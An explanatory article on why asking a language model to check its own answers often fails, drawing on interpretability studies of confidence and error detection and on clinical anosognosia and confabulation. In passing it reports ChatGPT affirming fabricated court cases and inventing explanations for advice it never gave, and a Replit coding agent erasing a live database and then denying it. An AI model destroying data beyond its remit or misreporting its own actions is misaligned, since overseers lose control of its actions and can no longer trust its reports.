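# Why asking a language model to find its own errors can fail: evidence from model studies and clinical confabulation

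## What happens when a model is asked whether it made a mistake?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model behind a conversational interface. These assistants make mistakes, and users tend to respond as they would with a person, by asking "Is that right?" or "How sure are you?" A self-check is any request for a model to judge, in words or numbers, whether something it produced is wrong. It takes almost no effort and nearly always gets a fluent reply.

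The New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a court filing of March 2023, and it supplied a decision named Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. Federal judge Castel found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that no court had issued the decision. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a "real" case, according to a passage of the ruling reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. ChatGPT answered that the cases "indeed exist" and were in "reputable legal databases", according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

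The opposite reply, an admission of error, is now at least as familiar. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the chatbot that answers a complaint with "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then often makes another error. An admission looks more like the result of a real check than a reassurance does, but it can come without one. For the AI Weirdness post *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, the blogger opened new chats and asked ChatGPT to account for advice it had never given, such as hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained where its reasoning had gone wrong. A model might reasonably play along with a joke about a giraffe, but ChatGPT also responded this way to an ordinary complaint that it had recommended planting radishes too late. It explained that it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes.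 This explanation can't have been based on its earlier advice, because there was none.

Whether such a reply carries information about the error depends on whether the model would have replied differently if its earlier answer had been right and the rest of the conversation had been the same. A reply that would have been the same either way carries no information about the error, even if it happens to be true, just as a shop that apologises to every customer will sometimes be apologising for a real fault.

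### What the earlier answer leaves behind

Whether a model's reply can depend on the error is partly determined by the information available to the model. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. An operation called attention lets the computation at each token use the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones. At the end of the text, the network turns its activations into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

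OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". When the user follows up an answer with "are you sure?", the application therefore has to send the earlier messages again, with role labels that mark which came from the user and which from the assistant. The model receives one long text containing the original question, its own answer and the new question, and predicts what comes next.

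A model asked whether it made a mistake has access to more information than a stranger reading the transcript would. Activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when the same model processes the same transcript, it computes the same activations over its old answer as it did the first time, apart from rounding differences. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note that in their set-up, supplying an answer as context yields "the exact same representation" just after it as generating the answer did. Attention can therefore still read whatever the network computed about the answer while writing it.

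Their experiments suggest that this includes a sort of evaluation. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, trivia questions and asked how confident it was in each answer. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might form an assessment as the answer ends and retrieve it later. To test which, the researchers changed the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, where the network cannot yet have processed any request for a confidence rating. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with high or low confidence raised or lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the position where the model is about to write its rating, the same intervention worked best in later layers, 30 to 35, as one would expect if the assessment passes from the first position to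 the second. Replacing the line-break activations in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one also lowered the rating, although the text of the question and answer had not changed.

This is good evidence for stored confidence on short factual answers. It is weaker for the long, reasoned answers people often want to check, because the main experiments suppressed written reasoning. When the researchers scrambled the answer and restored only the line-break position, they recovered only part of the original confidence, so the line break does not account for all of it. Stored confidence can also be wrong, and how far it can disagree with the signal that selected the answer is a separate question.

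Many models now write out private reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may not carry over to the next turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, shows visible text carrying over between turns "while reasoning tokens are discarded", although some models can access reasoning from earlier turns, according to OpenAI's newer documentation. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep earlier reasoning by default, while for older ones the system strips it out. When a user asks one of those older models why it chose an answer, the reasoning it wrote before answering is no longer in the text.

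A new session removes more. If the user pastes the old answer into a fresh chat, the model has the words, but they now stand under the user's label and after different text, so the network computes new activations for them and has no access to the old ones. If the user pastes nothing, as in the radish case, the model has only the user's claim that an error occurred. (What matters is the text and not the time elapsed. An application that resends the original transcript unchanged a month later, to the same model, recreates the old activations along with it.)

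### Four different requests

Suppose a model adds up a bill and gets the wrong total. A user could ask whether the total is wrong, which line went wrong, what the right total is, or why the model made the mistake. These questions are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on one and badly on another. They also require different evidence. An answer key is enough to check whether the total is wrong and whether a new one is right. Finding the faulty line requires the worked steps. Explaining why the model made the mistake requires information about the computation that produced it, which the key and the steps may not reveal.

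*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles the first three requests in separate stages. The system prompts the model to judge whether a solution is correct, then to identify the first faulty step, and then generates a new continuation from the step before it. It needs a special exit for when the model judges a solution wrong but then can't find an error in it.

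Models often fail to correct an answer even when they are told it is wrong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told only that its previous answer was incorrect fixed 16.9% of its errors. With hints from a separate detector about where the error was, it fixed 19.9%. A model can also fix an error without noticing it, by solving the problem again. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own failed solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its solutions incorrect and fixed 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% incorrect and fixed 29%. Li concludes that detecting and correcting errors are largely independent abilities. That may be true, but the detection figures are weak evidence for it. Li asked the models only about wrong solutions, so a model that called everything incorrect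 would have scored 100%.

Everyday wording mixes the requests further. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reproduces an existing benchmark's prompt, which begins "I think you are wrong are you sure? Just give me the correct answer". The prompt combines an accusation, a request for a verdict and a demand for a correction, so if the answer changes, it is hard to tell which of them caused the change.

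Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separately varied two things: what the user does (ask again, agree or object) and whether the message contains a replacement answer. Tran took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, still got wrong after the question was repeated once. Asking again over several more turns corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. But a plausible wrong answer from the user also turned many right answers into wrong ones, because the model was following the answer it had been given. An objection without a replacement answer also unsettled right answers, and it corrected almost no wrong ones. Tran's models are small by current standards, and the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones, but the experiment shows why a changed answer after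 a challenge is poor evidence that the model found its mistake.

### How to score a self-check

Li's detection figures show the problem with testing only on errors. A test that also includes right answers can mislead in a different way. In a hypothetical example, three checkers each judge the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Checker | Wrong answers called wrong (of 20) | Right answers called wrong (of 80) | Accurate verdicts (of 100) | d′ | Criterion |
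|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "correct" | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | total lean to "correct" |
| Lenient | 12 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Strict | 18 | 24 | 74 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The checker that labels every answer "correct" gets 80 of 100 verdicts right without detecting any of the 20 errors. It scores higher than the strict checker, which caught 18 of them. The problem gets worse as the model being checked gets better. If 98 of 100 answers were right, labeling them all "correct" would score 98%.

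The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a judge can tell two things apart from which answer the judge tends to give. H is the share of right answers that a checker calls correct, and F is the share of wrong answers that it calls correct. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the lenient checker, H is 72/80, or 0.90, and F is 8/20, or 0.40, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. When H and F are equal, d′ is zero, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Response bias, or the criterion, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is negative when the checker leans towards "correct" and positive when it leans towards "wrong". A sterner prompt might change c a lot without changing d′.

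Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives when asked, and evaluating it takes two measures. The first, calibration, is how closely that probability matches the actual rate of being right. If a model got 80 of the 100 answers right and gave 80% confidence for every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding the 20 errors. The second, AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The 80 right and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 pairs, so a count of 1,200 gives an AUROC of 0.75. The model that always gives 80% gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that gave 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one would get a perfect 1.0, despite being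 far too confident in its wrong answers.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, of which it got 75.5% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and an average calibration gap of 0.13. When the researchers then showed it each answer and asked it to say yes or no to whether the answer was correct, it confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones (d′ 1.67, criterion −1.34). Its judgments therefore carried information about which answers were wrong, despite a strong bias towards answering "correct". These rates imply that the answers Gemma rejected were wrong about 84% of the time, and the answers it confirmed were still wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 24.5% for all its answers.

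### Confabulation, hallucination and anosognosia

Neurologists observed fluent but mistaken self-reports long before chatbots existed. They call it confabulation when someone gives a false account without intending to deceive and without realizing it is invented. For example, a patient with severe memory loss who is asked about yesterday may describe an ordinary day at the office that never happened.

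"Hallucination" is the more common word for what models do. In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there. Applied to a language model, it means fluent output that is false or unsupported, like the Varghese decision. It describes only the output, whereas "confabulation" also implies that the speaker did not intend to deceive and was unaware of inventing anything. That can be hard to establish. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit erased a live database and then denied it. The denial was false, but its wording alone is not enough to tell whether anything in the system registered the falsehood. Some writers would use "confabulation" for every invention by a model, and others dispute that the word fits models at all.

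Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit after brain damage. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the term in 1914 for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. When asked to do something that takes both hands, such a patient may insist that both arms work or make an excuse for not trying. Anosognosia and confabulation can occur together, with the confabulation filling in for the deficit the patient does not perceive, but they are distinct conditions, and neurologists disagree about what causes the unawareness. The parallel with a failed self-check is clearest when a patient is asked whether the paralysed arm can move and says yes, as someone with a healthy arm would.

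## Why do some patients not notice a deficit, and why do they explain it away?

Babinski's two patients of 1914 were paralyzed on the left side of the body (hemiplegia) after a stroke in the right hemisphere of the brain. The second one said, "It is not as if I am paralyzed." According to Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, Babinski considered whether such patients were pretending and decided that they were not. He also left out patients with obvious dementia, who might miss a paralysis along with much else, so the remaining patients had largely intact minds but were wrong about a visible paralysis.

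When asked to clap, a patient who is unaware of a paralysed arm will move only one hand. In severe cases the patient may then claim to have clapped, as Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025) note in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*. One woman in Langer and Bogousslavsky's review insisted that the fingers of her paralysed hand would move if she tried, and asked the doctor whether he had seen them move. She also suggested that he step aside so that her paralysed leg would not kick him. Other patients admit to a lesser problem, such as a sprain or the effects of a recent cold. These excuses often draw on an illness the patient really has had, and they can become more elaborate when the examiner objects. The same patients may describe their other troubles quite accurately. One knew about her phlebitis and back pain, so a general refusal to think about illness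 can't fully explain why patients deny their paralysis.

People can also be unaware that they are blind. In the first century Seneca wrote of a woman who had suddenly lost her sight, did not know it, and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. She had noticed that she couldn't see, but wrongly blamed the darkness, as a sighted person in a dark room would rightly do. Neurologists call unawareness of blindness Anton syndrome, after Gabriel Anton, who described it in 1899. It typically follows damage to the visual areas of the brain, and the eyes may be healthy.

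### How clinicians grade it, and how common it is

Clinicians usually grade anosognosia by how much prompting the patient needs before admitting the paralysis. The standard four-point scale, which Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, begins with a general question about how the patient is. A patient who mentions the paralysis in reply scores 0. One who mentions it only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limbs scores 1. A patient who admits it only after the examination has demonstrated it scores 2, and one who doesn't admit it even then scores 3.

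Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, point out two weaknesses in such interviews. A patient who knows about the paralysis may not mention it because something else, such as pain, seems more important. And patients who are interviewed several times can learn which answers the examiner expects, and so falsely appear to have recovered awareness. Awareness also fluctuates, so a patient may answer appropriately and then deny the paralysis a few moments later.

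Published rates of anosognosia after right-hemisphere damage range from 13% to 58%, according to Simioni and colleagues. Part of the spread comes from whether researchers count patients who score 1. When they don't, the range falls to between 10% and about 32%. Rates also depend on when patients are tested. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and significant weakness on the left side, and found anosognosia in 32% at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months. A study in an emergency ward and one in a rehabilitation clinic could therefore report very different rates and both be accurate.

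The way patients are questioned also affects how many seem unaware of a deficit, particularly after damage to the left hemisphere, which often impairs language. Simioni and colleagues describe a study by Cocchini and others of 42 patients with such damage. Only 20 could complete a spoken interview, which identified 2 of them (10%) as anosognosic. Thirty could complete a test in which they looked at drawings of actions and rated on a visual scale how well they could perform them. Comparing their ratings with a caregiver's identified 12 (40%) as anosognosic. Some of the difference comes from the additional patients, but the second test also covered particular tasks, and a patient who admits that an arm is weak may still expect to manage those. Most researchers still think anosognosia is more common after damage to the right hemisphere, though it is unclear how much more common.

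### What could keep a patient from noticing

Babinski suggested that the patients had lost feeling in the limb. People normally know where an arm is without looking because of proprioception, the sense of position that comes from the muscles and joints. If a stroke abolishes it, patients receive no signal that contradicts their assumption that the arm still works, and they may not notice that the signal is missing. In 1990 Levine developed this idea into what he called a discovery theory, in which patients have to infer the loss by observing themselves, and a confused patient may fail to do so.

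Vocat and colleagues found considerable support for this. At three days, loss of proprioception was the factor most closely tied to anosognosia. At one week, disorientation and spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space (usually the left), mattered more. Patients with both neglect and proprioceptive loss were more likely to be anosognosic than patients with one or neither. There were exceptions, and earlier researchers had also described patients who could not feel the limb but knew it was paralysed, and others who denied the paralysis with sensation largely spared. Sensory loss makes the error more likely, but it does not explain why the error persists. Neglect does not explain why patients fail to discover the paralysis by looking, because most of those with both conditions still deny the weakness when an examiner shows them the limb on their right, where they attend normally.

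Other theories attribute the problem to a fault in monitoring movement. When someone tries to raise an arm, the motor system sends a command and predicts how the movement should feel. If the resulting sensations don't match the prediction, the person notices that something has gone wrong. Heilman proposed that in anosognosia the intention to move never forms, so there is no prediction and no mismatch to notice. Muscle recordings from one patient fitted this idea. Both sides of the brain supply the chest muscles, so these should tense even when someone tries to move a paralysed arm, but the patient's did not. However, another patient showed normal muscle activity when imagining two-handed actions.

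The intention and the prediction may also survive while the comparison with feedback fails, so that the patient experiences the movement that the motor system predicted. Beccherle and colleagues describe a test of this by Garbarini and colleagues, who asked patients to draw lines with the healthy hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. When healthy people do this, the lines bulge into ovals because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. The patients' lines bulged too, although the paralysed hand drew nothing, so their brains were evidently still planning its circles. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) cite supporting evidence from an earlier experiment by members of the same group. Patients had the illusion of moving the paralysed arm when they planned to move it themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move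 it.

This account convincingly explains why a patient claims to have clapped, but it covers only part of the disorder, because many patients who deny being paralysed do not claim to have moved. Langer and Bogousslavsky put the share who do at roughly a third for one-handed attempts and half for two-handed ones. The account also doesn't explain why the belief persists. An illusion of movement might last a second or two, but patients keep the belief through days of failing to dress themselves and being told by doctors and relatives what has happened.

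Babinski raised the possibility that patients were protecting themselves from the truth. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that some of Babinski's patients had feared this kind of disability for years before they apparently ignored it. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn argued that denial was a way of adapting to the stress of illness, and this view dominated for about three decades. The best evidence for it is that some patients seem to know more than they admit. Some deny the paralysis but stay in bed, or avoid tasks that would need the affected arm. Negative comments on a patient's performance improve awareness, but praise does not. One patient who had become aware after seeing himself on video was so distressed that he tried to avoid further sessions.

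There are strong objections to explaining anosognosia purely as an emotional defence. A paralysed right arm is at least as upsetting as a paralysed left one, so such a defence should appear about equally often on both sides. Paralysis from damage to nerves outside the brain almost never leads to anosognosia, although it can be just as disabling. Vocat and colleagues found no link between anosognosia and optimism or mood. In some patients, the denial disappears temporarily when doctors stimulate the balance organs, for example by running water into the ear, which is hard to explain if the cause is a psychological motive. One patient in Simioni and colleagues' review went from the worst score on the Bisiach scale to a perfect one and stayed there for two days.

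Gainotti nevertheless favours a motivational account, in which the stroke damages a system on the right side of the brain that helps people tolerate painful emotions. This would answer the objection about left and right, but not the one about water in the ear. The signs of hidden knowledge show that some part of the patient's brain has registered the paralysis, but that information could fail to reach the patient's verbal judgement without any motive keeping it out.

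None of these accounts explains well why some patients don't accept evidence that is in front of them. The two-factor theory, first developed for delusions, therefore adds a second factor. The first factor is a deficit that produces a misleading experience or removes a truthful one. For example, the arm may feel as though it moved, or the patient may feel nothing from it. The second is a failure to reject a belief that the rest of the evidence makes implausible. A patient with only the first would be briefly fooled and then work out the truth, as many patients with sensory loss do. Vuilleumier's ABC model similarly separates appreciating one's condition, forming a belief about it and checking that belief.

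Some evidence for the second factor does not concern patients' arms. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a word-guessing task in which patients received clues to a target word one at a time. Those with anosognosia kept their wrong guesses after new clues had ruled them out. But Vocat and colleagues found no relation between anosognosia and scores on frontal-lobe tests of mental flexibility, and a general failure to revise beliefs should also make patients wrong about their back pain. A defender could reasonably reply that the second factor does harm only where the first has produced a false idea, but this makes the theory harder to test. "Failure to reject" is also closer to a description of the problem than to a mechanism, and Langer and Bogousslavsky ask what process would make a hypothesis hard to reject.

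### What patients learn from trying and failing

Kirsch and colleagues examined this step directly in 26 people with left-sided paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke. Eleven had anosognosia, and 15 knew they were paralysed. The tasks were putting on gloves, cutting food with a knife and fork, and buttoning a shirt, all of which take two hands. Patients first rated, from 0 to 10, how well they could do the task in their current state. They then had up to a minute to try it, rated how well they had done, and answered the first question again. Each patient did this twice with different objects, once with the object to the left of the body and once to the right. Because many of the patients had neglect, the researchers expected them to miss more of what happened on the left.

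Before trying, the anosognosic patients rated their ability far higher than the aware patients did. After failing, most of them recognised the failure and lowered their ratings, by about as much on the left as on the right. The researchers had predicted otherwise. Neglect had not stopped the patients from noticing that they had failed, at least when an experimenter had just drawn their attention to the task.

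The two sides differed in the third rating. After an attempt on the right, most patients stayed close to the failure they had just reported, and only three raised their estimate again. After an attempt on the left, most raised it, and only three left it unchanged. The average rise was statistically significant on the left (p = 0.003) but not on the right (p = 0.18). One patient explained that putting on gloves would be no problem at home: "I just could not do it now." The patient accepted that this attempt had failed but did not treat the failure as evidence about the arm.

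The researchers described the revision with a simple formula:

new estimate = first estimate + w × (rating of the attempt − first estimate)

Here w is the weight that the patient gives to the attempt. Suppose a patient first says 8 and then rates the attempt at 2. If w is 1, the new estimate is 2, and the patient has fully taken in the failure. If w is 0.25, the new estimate is 6.5. Kirsch and colleagues calculated w in two ways. The first divided the patient's stated confidence in the rating of the attempt by the sum of that confidence and their stated confidence in the first estimate. The second set w to 1/(1 + ν), where ν was a neglect score from standard attention tests, so more severe neglect meant less weight. For attempts on the left, the second version came significantly closer to the estimates patients actually gave, so the separate attention tests predicted whether patients would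 learn from the failure better than their stated confidence did.

These results need repeating because they come from 11 anosognosic patients who made a single attempt on each side. The difference between left and right in how far the estimates rose only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and the patients initially overestimated themselves on both sides. The aware patients are a weak comparison for the revision because their ratings started near zero and had almost no room to fall. Still, the experiment counts against any theory in which anosognosic patients never perceive their failures. Most of these patients did perceive them, a pattern clinicians call emergent awareness, and some then returned to the old belief within the same session.

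### False memories and the check that should reject them

Patients who confabulate about their past raise a similar question, since a moment's thought should often rule out the false memory. Clinicians have long divided these confabulations into two kinds. In 1901 Bonhoeffer separated spontaneous, dream-like inventions from what he called confabulations of embarrassment, which seemed to cover a gap in memory. Kopelman later introduced the terms in common use, "provoked" and "spontaneous", according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memories. Provoked confabulations, which healthy people sometimes produce too, occur in response to a question or a memory test, while spontaneous ones come without prompting.

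Some patients act on their spontaneous confabulations. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a burst aneurysm and believed that she worked there. She repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. A young lawyer with inflammation of the brain searched desperately for her files, convinced that a court was expecting her. Most such false ideas go back to something real, usually a habit. The psychiatrist had spent her working life seeing patients and believed she still did. According to *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality* (Schnider, 2003), many authors assume that spontaneous confabulation is a more severe form of the provoked kind. That now looks doubtful, since patients can give many false answers in memory tests without ever acting on a false belief.

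Confabulating patients don't invent an answer to every question. When researchers asked them what they had done on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, they said they didn't know, as healthy people do. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* treats this as a refutation of the old idea that patients invent memories to cover embarrassing gaps, which predicts that they would do so wherever there is a gap. The finding is a serious problem for that idea, although some brief, provoked confabulations may still be attempts to fill a gap. It suggests that something has to come to mind before a patient confabulates. If so, the fault lies partly in the next step, when a person would normally check whether what came to mind is true.

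*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested that check by using a mistake that healthy people make too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that in Erickson and Mattson's original experiment, people gave the expected wrong answer to 52% of such questions, even after a warning that some might be distorted. The rate fell to about 27% when the researchers turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked people only to judge them true or false.

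The 2010 study also asked people to verify statements, which takes little memory search and so mostly involves checking. The researchers compared patients who confabulated, patients who did not, and controls. They varied how close in meaning the wrong name in a false statement was to the right one. Some wrong names were related to the right one, as Moses is to Noah (both are Old Testament figures), and others were unrelated. All three groups accepted more false statements when the names were closer in meaning. Both patient groups did worse than the controls on related names, but only the confabulating patients also accepted an unusual number of statements with unrelated names.

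Related names are hard to check, so a patient with brain damage might fail to reject them for many reasons. Unrelated names should be easy to reject, because nothing about them fits. The confabulating patients had trouble even with these, which is evidence that they had lost a rather basic check that the other patients kept. Response bias is another possible explanation, but a general tendency to answer "true" should also affect answers about related names, and the other patients struggled with those too. The study supports a failure of monitoring, but it tested general knowledge, and most confabulations that get patients into trouble are about their own lives. It therefore doesn't show that the same failure was why the psychiatrist went off to see her patients.

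### When a sincere answer carries no information

A single stroke can both paralyse a limb and cut off the information a person would use to notice the paralysis. If none of that information reaches the patient, a "yes" to "Can you move your left arm?" is sincere, but the belief behind it no longer depends on the state of the arm. Asking the patient to think harder doesn't restore the missing information.

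In less complete cases, a patient's answer depends on which question the doctor asks. Most of Kirsch and colleagues' patients gave an informative answer when asked how well they had just done. When asked moments later what they could do in general, they gave much less informative answers, especially after an attempt on the left, because the failure had not changed their belief about what they could do.

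A patient can admit a deficit without believing in it. The woman who told her doctor to step out of the way of her leg seemed to give in after he had confronted her repeatedly. "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am", she said. Asked very soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said no. By her own account, she had based the admission on what the doctor said, so a doctor who was wrong about the arm might have obtained it just as easily.

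## Can a model tell that an answer it has just given is wrong?

A language model's answer usually stays in the text, so the model is often in a better position to notice an error than a patient whose stroke has cut off all information about an arm. But this helps only if some part of the model's computation can produce a result that conflicts with the answer. Experiments show that this can happen, at least for short factual questions.

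### How a system could disagree with its own answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. If the software always picks the most probable option, a method called greedy decoding, the answer will be Sydney. If the model can then judge this answer only by the same probabilities, Sydney will still rank above Canberra. The model could report that it isn't very sure, since 0.6 is well short of 1, but it couldn't identify Canberra as the better answer. In such a system, a single first-order signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence in it.

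A second-order signal evaluates an answer after it has been selected, and is partly separate from the signal that selected it. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) developed this idea for human decisions, treating judging one's own choice as the same kind of computation as judging someone else's. People often notice their mistakes without feedback, which Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, attribute to processing that continues after the decision. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may guess one and realise at once that it is wrong.

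A transformer could do something similar. To produce the answer, it has to retrieve a fact using only the question. Once the answer is in the text, it can process the question and answer together and assess how well they fit. These are different computations, so the model can produce an answer and then assess it as a poor fit.

First-order signals can still be useful for finding errors. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, traces research on them back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gives an option can match fairly closely how often such options are right. When Kumaran and colleagues gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which measures how likely the network was to produce those words, predicted whether the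 answer was right with an AUROC of 0.76. Gemma's stated confidence did slightly worse, at 0.74. A program that flagged every low-probability answer would therefore catch many errors without any second-order signal.

The better evidence for a second-order signal is that Gemma's verdicts on its answers don't follow these probabilities closely. Log-probability predicted whether Gemma would call an answer correct with an AUROC of only 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers alone, log-probability was no better than guessing (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. How strongly the network favoured an answer therefore doesn't separate the errors Gemma catches from those it misses. Kumaran and colleagues' earlier study of stated confidence also supports a second-order signal. The intervention that altered confidence when applied just after the answer had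 no effect when applied at the position where the model starts to write it.

### What the two verdicts are worth

In the error-detection experiment, Gemma first answered each question in a few words, without written reasoning, and picked one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it then received the question and its answer, and output only Y or N to indicate whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received its verdict as well and answered the question again. The researchers used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling could not produce a better answer on the second attempt. Because the second prompt was new, the verdicts did not depend on activations left over from the first stage.

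As noted earlier, Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right, and confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Gemma says "correct" | Gemma says "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |
| Share of these verdicts that are accurate | 82% | 84% | |

A verdict of "wrong" adds much more to what a user already knew than a verdict of "correct", though the two look about equally reliable. A "wrong" verdict raises the chance of an error from 24.5% to 84%, while a "correct" verdict raises the chance that the answer is right only from 75.5% to 82%.

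This is because Gemma says "correct" so readily. It does so for 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so the verdict is only 1.4 times as likely when the answer is right. It says "wrong" about 32% of errors and 2% of right answers, which makes that verdict 16 times as likely when there is an error. Odds of an error of about 1 to 3 therefore become about 5 to 1. (The exact figure is sensitive to rounding, because it depends on a handful of rejected right answers. The published d′ of 1.67 and criterion of −1.34 imply that a "wrong" was accurate about 87% of the time.)

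Even so, Gemma rejected only 78 of the 245 errors, a little under a third. A user who relied on the self-check would accept the other 167.

A model's verdict of "wrong" is also less reliable when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose a more accurate model got 950 of 1,000 answers right but rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as Gemma. It would reject 16 of its 50 errors and 19 of its right answers, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken. For its rejections to be as reliable as Gemma's, it would have to reject a much smaller share of its right answers.

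Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, got 58.5% of its answers right. It confirmed 95.0% of those and endorsed 50.4% of the wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, it was right about 88% of the time when it called an answer wrong and about 73% of the time when it called one correct. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was almost the same as Gemma's (d′ 1.63), but it caught a larger share of its errors, about half, because it leaned less towards "correct" (criterion −0.83).

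Gemma rejected some wrong answers much more easily than others. The researchers had another model write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and asked Gemma to judge them. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. It accepted 59% of its own errors on the same questions. This is what one would expect if the check assesses how well an answer fits the question, since Gemma had produced its own errors because they seemed to fit. (Plausibility may not be the whole explanation, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' even when nothing in the prompt identifies the source.)

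The check also worked much less well on another task. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the "neutral" items, the only ones where it often revised its answer, its sensitivity was just 0.53. It confirmed 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, and on average it was more confident in the wrong answers it confirmed than in the right ones. Success at checking trivia answers is therefore weak evidence that the same model can check other kinds of answers.

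### What the network encodes and the verdict leaves out

Gemma had largely settled its verdict on an answer before it reached the request for that verdict. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They trained it on the activations at the line break just after the answer, which comes before the request. At layer 30, the probe predicted whether Gemma would say yes or no with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for log-probability, stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness combined. Among wrong answers, the gap was wider, at 0.958 against 0.715.

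Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the network contains more information about its own accuracy than its output shows. This probe alone doesn't establish that, because they trained it to predict Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Even a perfect probe would therefore reproduce any bias in the verdict. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness.

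There is more direct evidence that a model's activations can hold information about errors that its reports leave out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes that separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where the models' stated confidence did little better than chance. AUROCs in this range are useful but far too low to identify every error.

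Finding information in activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer and restored single positions, as in their earlier study. Over 1,000 trials, scrambling cut sensitivity from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too.

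They also did the reverse, leaving the answer intact and replacing the activations at a single position with an average. Replacing the line break alone made almost no difference. Replacing the last token of the answer destroyed error detection at early and middle layers, and replacing both did more damage. At layer 27, sensitivity was 0.82 with only the answer token replaced and 0.31 with both. The line break therefore carries enough information for a self-check, but the network can detect errors without it because the end of the answer carries much of the same information. Qwen showed the same pattern.

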